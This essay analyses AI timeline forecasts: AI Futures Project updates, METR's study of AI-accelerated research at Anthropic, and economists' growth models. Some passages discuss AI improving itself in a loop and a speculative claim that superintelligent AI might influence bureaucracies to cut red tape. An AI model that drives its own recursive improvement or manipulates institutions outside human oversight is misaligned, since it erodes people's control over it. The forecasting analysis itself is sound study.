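The doubling time also relies on Anthropic's employee surveys, in which average uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, implying a doubling time of about two months. The authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey followed an unusually capable model, Mythos Preview. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always overstate the benefit by the same proportion, the doubling time is still correct, but if they have grown more enthusiastic as the models improved, the true doubling time is longer.

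The other addition is an extrapolation from revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the model extends this relationship until revenue reaches the level the forecasters expect when an Automated Coder arrives. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers. The revenue level expected for an Automated Coder is also another guess.

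The three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person chose the inputs for all three methods and they share the same projections of chips and software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs.

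The August version also includes the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms. Adding this delay, which Ord's analysis emphasises, made very fast takeoffs less likely.

### Three forecasters with one model

In August 2026, Kokotajlo forecast a slightly earlier date than he had when *AI 2027* came out. In between, his forecast had moved more than a year later and then back.

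| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Frequent revisions aren't a fault in themselves. A forecaster who learns that coding agents are improving faster than expected should move the date earlier, and one who can already predict the direction of the next revision should make it now. These medians have moved in both directions, so they don't show the steady drift that would suggest a consistent bias. But willingness to revise isn't evidence of accuracy, which nobody can judge for this milestone until it arrives or the likely dates pass.

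The moves also reflect more than new evidence. The milestone and the whole model changed in December 2025. In August, the authors stated explicitly that their dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. They had previously been unclear about this, though some had already been assuming it. Part of any difference between the April and August dates could therefore come from a change in the question.

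The spread of each forecast is a better guide to its uncertainty than the movement of its median. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave these dates for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

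Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland used the same model, and their early dates are only five months apart. Their late dates differ by 40 years because they trust the model to different degrees. Kokotajlo mostly accepted its result. Halstead thought the result was overconfident, and lowered the model's 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 percent. Lifland allowed for undiscovered mistakes in the model, as he had in 2025, and for the possibility that companies will run short of useful training data.

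## METR's study of research speed inside Anthropic

The AI Futures Project's August forecasts depended on how much AI was already speeding up research inside AI companies, which outsiders could estimate only from surveys and small experiments. METR then got access to Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI. This was the first large test of takeoff models against a company's own records, and it suggests that the feedback loop in those models has already started. But Anthropic kept most of the strongest evidence out of the published report.

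### Eleven weeks of access

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most such information had previously come from AI companies themselves.

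The data included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR dated each of these by the day most employees could first use it. Release dates would have been misleading, because a model can help with research before anyone outside the company knows it exists. METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

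METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's stated reason was to avoid helping other AI developers. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the analysis. Even full publication might not have settled the question, because much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it.

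### Twice the earlier pace

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate of the speedup, which also draws on evidence that isn't public, is "around twice", though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

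Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models, which would make its own record the better guide. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, raises the possibility that Anthropic instead optimises its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks. The public data aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

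A faster steady trend fits the scores, but a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace also fits well, as a LessWrong user found by redrawing METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026). The unreleased models rule out a single jump with progress otherwise continuing as before, though *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that someone looking only at released models could argue for it (Mowshowitz, 2026). Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and are probably versions of the same models, so they add little independent evidence.

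A forecaster who treats a single jump as part of the trend will expect too much progress later. Such a jump could happen because a model is much larger than its predecessors, which could put it temporarily ahead of the trend. METR saw Anthropic's figures for training compute and is confident that faster growth in compute didn't cause the overall acceleration.

Anthropic's public statements were slightly more cautious than its private ones. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same document was just below 2, and it considered more than 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July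 models was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that about 80 percent of the current acceleration is due to AI, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers told METR they saw "signs of life". If METR is right, the acceleration comes mainly from people working faster with AI's help.

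Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50 percent. Researchers who work faster can make use of more experiments, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more chips as AI made them more productive. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

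If labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the resulting acceleration on a logarithmic scale. Labour's share of the total is then 55 percent of METR's 80 percent, or 44 percent. METR's finding about training compute doesn't answer this objection, which concerns the compute used for experiments.

Part of this dispute is about definitions. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, someone could reasonably credit AI with the whole gain. But whether the gain needed more chips matters for forecasting takeoff, because an acceleration that needs more chips at every step can't run on software alone, and chips take much longer to supply. Tadepalli's argument also relies on Anthropic's incentives, which are weaker evidence than figures for what it did.

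Both uncertainties affect the number that forecasters need, which is how much faster progress is because of AI:

AI-driven pace = 1 + AI's share × (overall pace − 1)

| Estimate of overall pace | If AI's share is 80% | If AI's share is 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9, METR's central estimate | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 1.63, after a separate jump at Mythos | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 1.4, with all developers' models included | 1.3 | 1.2 |

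Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. That forecast was far too low by METR's central estimates, but about right by the bottom row.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour speed-up

Doubling the overall pace of progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and hadn't seen the unredacted report.

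Cotra measures progress by effective compute and assumes that training compute kept growing at its old rate, so all the extra speed had to come from algorithms. If algorithms normally supply a share *s* of progress, doubling the total requires algorithmic progress to speed up by a factor of:

1 + 1/*s*

This gives 3 if algorithms normally supply half of progress and 2.5 if they supply two thirds. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3, widened to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

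Cotra also assumes that labour and experimental compute are about equally important for finding better algorithms, and that experimental compute stayed on its old trend:

algorithmic progress ∝ labour^½ × experimental compute^½

Under this formula, labour has to increase by the square of the required speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.

Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's human workforce is growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to help more and more to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of faster progress, the necessary labour speed-up is about tenfold, though it could be substantially more or less. This means each researcher would have to think, read, write and do everything else ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because people in large teams spend time coordinating and duplicate some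 of one another's work.

The weight given to labour makes a large difference, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find:

| Labour's weight in research | Labour needed for algorithms to improve 2 times as fast | Labour needed for 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55, Greenblatt's figure | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.5, Cotra's figure | 4 times | 9 times |
| ⅓, Ho and Whitfill's figure | 8 times | 27 times |

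The assumption about experimental compute matters just as much. If Anthropic increased that compute in step with labour, as Tadepalli expects, each would need to rise only 2 to 3 times above its old trend to produce the same result.

That assumption also determines how METR's finding bears on older takeoff models. In one of Forethought's examples, chips limit research so severely that even unlimited AI labour could only double the pace of software progress. That example is too pessimistic if algorithmic progress is 2.5 times faster on labour alone. But if extra chips supplied much of the speed-up, the finding is a much weaker test of whether compute will be a bottleneck.

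### Self-reports and lines of code

Cotra's tenfold figure is close to the informal estimate of Anthropic's staff, who say internal models make them about 12 times as productive. METR has good reason not to put much weight on such reports, because people can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a trial with open-source developers in early 2025, participants believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Those developers had little experience with AI tools, so Anthropic's staff may not make the same error.

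In May 2026, METR (2026) also criticised a survey of Anthropic staff that the company had used to argue AI was far from automating research. The problems included a small sample, leading framing, overly coarse answer options and a missing answer that Anthropic had counted as a "no". These flaws make staff surveys weak evidence of either fast or slow progress.

Greenblatt also doubted the survey figures. Anthropic had reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he wrote that the model was very unlikely to have made employees four times as fast at everything.

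In July, Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original time-horizon study, tried to estimate Anthropic's productivity gain from the amount of code its staff produced. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each contributing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstated the true gain.

Kwa's argument was that eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, because researchers also have to think, talk to colleagues and wait for experiments. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the simplest economic model gives a gain of:

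8^½ ≈ 2.8

This estimate barely changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work, as long as researchers divide their time sensibly. It changes much more if the new code is less useful than the old. AI often writes longer code to do the same job, and people use it to write code they wouldn't previously have bothered with.

| Assumption about the new code | Increase in useful code | Researcher speed-up |
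|---|---|---|
| As useful per line as the old code | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 1.83 times as long for the same job | 4.4 times | 2.1 times |
| 1.5 times as long, and half of it nearly worthless | 2.7 times | 1.6 times |

METR's 2025 trial produced the figure of 1.83, with a confidence interval of 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa thought a speed-up of about 2.5 times was a reasonable central estimate. Some colleagues at METR disagreed, and one argued that no single measurement could support such a firm conclusion.

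Kwa's estimate and Cotra's are hard to reconcile. Kwa considered only help with coding, up to June. If both are right, the speed-up must have roughly quadrupled by November, or AI must be helping a great deal with the rest of research. Either is possible, since Anthropic's models improved and people gave them more to do. But a smaller labour speed-up combined with more compute for experiments would explain the same acceleration without such a large change.

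### The AI Futures Project's November forecasts

Five days after METR's report came out, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's figures that AI is speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

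Kokotajlo previously gave a 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Lifland's August median for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone than either, was January 2030.

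They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | What it does | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Extends staff reports of how much AI helps, assuming exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Extends Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
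| Uplift per ECI point | Extends the growing benefit of each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model | Assumes that a software intelligence explosion happens | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The two dates for research taste are only two months apart. One of them ignores uncertainty about the inputs, and which one depends on how the method treats those inputs. For uplift per ECI point, the December date relies on staff reports, while the July date assumes there was no meaningful automation a year ago.

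The first three methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, which could make their dates too late. The labour-uplift method relies on staff reports, and its date would be too early if those reports are exaggerated. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis as well.

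Most of the dates fall within a year of one another, but the methods aren't independent, because nearly all of them use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data. If AI is actually speeding up research 1.3-fold, several of the dates would move later together.

The filtered model has a further weakness. The forecasters kept only the August simulations in which AI sped up progress 1.7-fold by November, a result to which the model had given a probability of less than 4 percent. Filtering is a sensible way to update a model that is basically right, but such an unlikely result is also evidence that something in the model is wrong. If so, the simulations they kept may have matched for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault and reached no strong conclusions. When they also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the date moved later, because AI's contribution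 then had to grow more slowly than in a typical simulation kept by the first filter.

Mowshowitz wasn't surprised by METR's result and made only minor changes to his expectations. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and people inside AI companies had been warning about acceleration for some time. The forecasters who changed their minds most had given less weight to such statements. They had some reason to, because the staff surveys were so unreliable, but if METR is right, discounting the companies' claims made their August forecasts worse.

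### Research work without clear answers

The doubled pace in METR's study applies to well-specified tasks, where success is easy to judge, and METR says its link to broader real-world ability is uncertain. Even progress on well-specified tasks is getting harder to measure, because Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming saturated. Two weeks after the Anthropic report, Kinniment and colleagues wrote that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly but getting harder to measure.

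Naam thinks the AI Futures Project's new forecasts, like its old ones, mistake benchmark progress for progress on real work, where OpenAI and Google measured far shorter time horizons on their own employees' tasks.

A short horizon on real work is compatible with METR's estimate, because researchers can work much faster with an AI that completes small pieces of a project, even if it usually fails to complete the whole project alone. The short horizon is a more serious problem for the 2027 forecasts, because a Superhuman AI Researcher has to do the whole project without people. One possible reply is that Anthropic's models are far ahead of OpenAI's. Naam wants Anthropic to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's, which would let outsiders check whether they are.

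## AI as Normal Technology and economists' growth models

Most of the forecasts so far are about what AI will be able to do. Forecasters also disagree about how long the world will take to change once AI can do it. In April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* came out, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its transformative effects to take decades. They call this their median outcome and don't put probabilities on it.

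### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Individuals and businesses then adopt the products and learn to use them. Finally, organisations and laws change to make full use of them. Faster invention doesn't remove the limits on the later stages.

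These limits are strictest where mistakes can cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, partly because complex models are hard to test for every situation that might arise. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

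Their main historical comparison is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied in 1990. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* recounts that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and took about 40 years from the first power stations to supply half. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and left the rest of the factory alone, including the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work. They also had to retrain workers and find new ways to manage them.

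Steam was also slow to raise productivity. The IMF (2025) cites the historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that it did so in Britain only after 1830, partly because the industries that used it were still a small part of the economy.

The comparison between AI and electric motors is stronger for reorganisation than for installation. A factory owner had to buy motors and often put up a new building, whereas an office can start using a new AI model the same day on computers it already owns. But the office still has to decide who checks the AI's work, who is liable for its mistakes and which jobs to redesign, and fast delivery doesn't make those decisions easier. However, AI might help with the redesign, which electric motors couldn't do for factories.

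### No single threshold

In *AGI is not a milestone*, from May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal because nobody could miss a nuclear explosion and its effects were immediate. They think the arrival of AGI will be neither obvious nor immediate in its effects, so if a company announced that it had built AGI, businesses and governments would have no particular reason to change their plans that day.

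They also argue that every type of definition of AGI fails. Definitions based on effects, such as outperforming people at most paid work, describe the whole economy as well as the AI. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on patients. Definitions based on understanding or reasoning are hard to test, and definitions based on benchmarks encourage companies to build systems that score well on them without being useful.

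Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will become good enough to automate most tasks at very different times in different industries, rather than at a single threshold. They expect people to move to work that AI can't yet do, which will increasingly consist of supervising AI. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look much as it did in 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think the outcome depends too much on political and institutional choices.

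"AI as Normal Technology" makes one prediction that others can check fairly soon. It predicts that AI won't forecast events such as elections meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software. AI systems have since roughly matched the best human forecasters on short-term questions, but they don't yet have the clear lead that would refute the prediction.

### Acceleration inside a laboratory

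The AI Futures Project replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its biggest disagreement with them is over self-improvement. It expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and to become so capable that their arguments about what AI can't do no longer apply. It also argues that the most aggressive users will determine how quickly AI spreads, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious ones. AI companies can use their own models as soon as they work, they face little regulation, and their staff are unusually good at using AI. If those models speed up AI research, the companies could reach superintelligence before most hospitals or law firms have finished reorganising around AI.

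METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This supports the first part of the argument, because the acceleration didn't depend on anyone else reorganising. The next part is much more speculative. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to help overcome the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. No current evidence can test that, and a government that feared such a system might add rules instead.

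The two sides disagree even about how quickly people are adopting AI now. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, often without their hospital's involvement. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) cites an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The surveys counted different uses and reached different doctors, which could easily account for the gap.

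The number of people who have used AI is also a poor measure of how much work it does. About 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on a given day. The AI Futures Project responds that hours don't measure importance well, because an official could use AI for a few minutes to set a country's tariffs. This is true of some decisions, but economic growth on the scale of an industrial revolution would require AI to do a large share of the work.

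In November 2025, members of both teams published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine Asterisk. They defined "strong AGI" as AI that learns, adapts, works independently and coordinates at least as well as top humans, while being faster and cheaper. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI exists, and that it won't be one if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade.

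That leaves a narrower disagreement about whether a company can build strong AGI in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't, because AI will have to learn from work in real organisations. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve, partly because developers had to prove them safe in easier traffic before putting them into harder traffic. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay comes from how much data current AI needs, which better learning methods could reduce.

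In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, another Asterisk piece, Ajeya Cotra asked Narayanan whether AI might learn general skills where data is plentiful and transfer them to tasks such as booking travel. If it can, it will have much less need to learn inside organisations. AI's success in mathematics, where answers are easy to check, doesn't settle whether skills will transfer in this way.

Some of the common ground has since disappeared. Both teams expected that strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029, and that AI in early 2029 would still be unable to discover new science independently. AI has already solved famous open problems in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with the second expectation. In November 2025, the median forecasts for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. A year later, after METR's study of Anthropic, the AI Futures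 Project changed its forecasts to much earlier dates.

### What changed by November 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor changed their views less. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a nonprofit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). They place themselves between people who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them.

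| Question | Their position in 2025 | Their position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI's abilities keep improving quickly? | Abilities will increase, but the argument doesn't depend on how fast | Yes |
| Could AI automate AI research? | Possibly, but the field is nowhere close | They take it seriously and want to measure progress towards it |
| What sets the pace of AI's effects? | Human and organisational change | Human and organisational change |
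| What should governments do? | Make society more resilient | Make society more resilient and seriously reform institutions |

The largest change is that they now pay more attention to automated AI research. In 2025 they hardly discussed it, because they thought better technical design couldn't remove obstacles outside the AI system, though they acknowledged in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if AI learned to improve itself. It comes first on their 2026 research agenda. Kapoor and colleagues report that in their initial tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. This is evidence that AI can't yet fully automate research, but it doesn't conflict with METR's finding, which is mostly about people working faster with AI's help.

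Kapoor and colleagues also now put more emphasis on removing bottlenecks. For example, clinical trials may delay new medicines even if AI designs drugs quickly. They want to know whether computer simulation could replace some testing and whether regulators could work differently. Their forecast therefore depends partly on policy, since successful reforms would make AI's effects arrive sooner. This also makes the forecast harder to test, because they give no dates and could attribute unexpectedly fast change to unexpectedly good reforms.

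### How one slow task holds back the rest

Economists have a mathematical version of the argument about bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, ask how much automation contributed to past growth and what this implies for AI. Both are economists at Stanford. They treat the economy as a set of tasks that all have to be done. With two tasks, a simple version of their formula is:

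*Y* = (*Y*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + *Y*₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

*Y* is total output, and *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are the amounts of each task. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of the other. The tasks are substitutes if σ is above 1, so plenty of one can replace the other, and complements if σ is below 1, so production requires both.

Suppose a company designs medicines and tests them on patients, and AI can automate the design but not the testing. If σ is ½, the formula becomes 1 ÷ (1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂). When the output of each task is 2, total output is 1. The table shows how total output changes as AI produces more designs while testing stays the same, and compares this with tasks that are substitutes, scaled to start from the same total.

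| Increase in the automated task | Total output if σ = ½ | Total output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

If design and testing are complements, even unlimited designs can only double output, because every medicine still needs testing. If the company doubled the amount of testing by moving its designers into it, output could rise to at most four times its original level.

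Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. They also explain why growth might stay slow for a long time and then rise sharply. If σ is ½ and workers stay in their current tasks, making the output of a group of tasks unlimited multiplies total output by 1 ÷ (1 − *s*), where *s* is the group's original share of the economy's costs. Tasks with a 2 percent share add about 2 percent to total output. A 50 percent share doubles it, a 90 percent share raises it tenfold and a 99 percent share raises it a hundredfold. Most of the gain comes from the last few tasks, which is why Jones (2026) says in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links.

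The history of computing fits this pattern. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that the computing power on a modern desk is about 100 million times that of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet American growth stayed at around 2 percent a year. The idea predates today's AI. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, describes a 2017 model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which AI can generate ideas but the sectors that are hardest to improve still limit growth.

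### What past automation implies

To apply the theory, Jones and Tonetti estimated which tasks American businesses had automated and when. No dataset records this, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". They found that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from workers who improve slowly to machines that improve quickly.

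They then calculated what would have happened if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950 but machines had kept improving. The United States would have lost 87 percent of its growth up to 2023 in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more workers and equipment don't explain. Better machines helped much less when people still did the same set of tasks, because those tasks limited overall growth.

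In the model's projections, automation produces ideas, which lead to further automation. If AI continues the pattern of the whole private business sector, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth keeps accelerating and income becomes infinite around 2060. That date marks when the model's last weak links disappear, since infinite income is impossible in reality. Jones and Tonetti describe all these numbers as preliminary.

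*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, argues that even the fast case is too slow. It reports that growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13 percent a year by 2040, but it predicts at least 30 percent because it expects automation to happen sooner. The economy would double about every six years at 13 percent growth and about every two and a half years at 30 percent.

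*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) identifies the assumptions behind this gap. The Jones and Tonetti model has a single stock of ideas that improves every task, so it can't represent AI research that makes AI itself much better. Its researchers can't concentrate on the tasks that limit economic growth, even though those tasks would offer the largest rewards. It also has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow as quickly as companies built chips.

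These objections affect the model's predicted dates more than its logic. The model estimates how quickly weak links would disappear if the future resembled a period when AI systems did no research, so forecasters can't use it to predict whether AI research will accelerate. But a company that automates all of its own research still can't make patients respond to a drug any sooner. The explosive growth some critics expect would happen only if AI and robots also took over the physical tasks and building those robots did not become the next weak link.

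### Explosive growth when AI can do every task

Tom Davidson made the case for much faster growth in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), another report for Open Philanthropy. He defined explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30 percent a year. For most of history, a larger economy supported more people, who had more ideas, which made the economy larger still. This loop weakened once richer families began having fewer children. AI could restore it, because a richer economy can build more AI workers.

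A simplified model shows why this matters. Suppose AI and robots can do every task, so that machines are the only input that limits production. If nothing wears out, then:

growth rate = share of output reinvested × yearly output per unit of capital

If people reinvest a fifth of output and each dollar of machinery and AI produces 50 cents of output a year, the economy grows by 10 percent a year. Technology that doubles output per dollar raises growth to 20 percent. Research by the growing AI workforce can keep improving the technology, so growth accelerates. In an ordinary economy this doesn't happen, because adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains.

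Davidson thought explosive growth this century was plausible but far from certain. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the arguments and finds that standard growth models predict it if AI can replace people in most or all tasks. The paper also takes seriously the possibility that regulation could prevent such growth by restricting how companies develop and use AI. The models don't include regulation, so the dispute again depends on how institutions respond, which is the question Narayanan and Kapoor raise.

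### GATE

Davidson's 2021 argument addressed what would happen after AI could do the work. Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous; Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) also models how AI reaches that point. The model combines three parts.

The first part covers AI development. Investment buys chips and pays for research on better hardware and software, which together determine effective compute. The second part covers automation. The effective compute used for training determines what share of tasks AI can do, and the compute left for running AI determines how much work it does on them. The last part is a growth model of the whole economy. Automation raises output, and investors decide how much of it to spend on more chips and research instead of consumption. That spending can then lead to further automation.

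With its default settings, GATE predicts growth far above modern rates before AI can do every task. It also implies that investors should already be spending many times what they actually spend on AI. This gap could mean that investors underestimate the technology, but it could equally mean that they see obstacles the model leaves out, such as regulation and uncertainty about whether AI will work as well as hoped. Users can change the settings in an online version to see which assumptions produce the fast growth, though this doesn't show which assumptions are right.

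GATE can produce fast growth even though it also treats tasks as complements, so that weak links limit output. It differs from Jones and Tonetti's model mainly in how quickly the weak links disappear. Jones and Tonetti base the rate of automation on decades of American economic data. In GATE, tasks become automatable as training compute passes a series of thresholds, and compute can grow very quickly. The two models would give much more similar forecasts if economists knew how much training compute it takes to automate each kind of work, the quantity Cotra tried to estimate from biology.

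### Economists' estimates

Economists' published estimates are mostly lower than these models' fast scenarios, but they vary widely. Jones and Tonetti contrast two estimates from 2024 of AI's effect over the next decade. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated 0.7 points. After ten years, the economy would be at most about 1 percent larger than it would otherwise have been under the first estimate, and about 7 percent larger under the second.

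| Forecast | What it assumes about AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Modest savings on a limited set of tasks | Under 0.1 points of extra productivity growth a year for a decade |
| Aghion and Bunel | Larger savings on more tasks | 0.7 points a year for a decade |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical case | Automation follows the pattern of the whole business sector | 2.5% growth by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | The whole economy behaves like the computer industry | Growth explodes around 2060 |
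| Bayesian Investor | Automation comes earlier than in either case | At least 30% growth by 2040 |

The two 2024 estimates mainly concern what AI of that period could do, so they aren't forecasts of an economy with AGI. Someone could accept Acemoglu's figure for the AI he considered and still expect explosive growth from AI that can do every job. Economists as a group also don't seem to expect much less from the technology itself than computer scientists do, since the two groups on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave similar answers in its early surveys.

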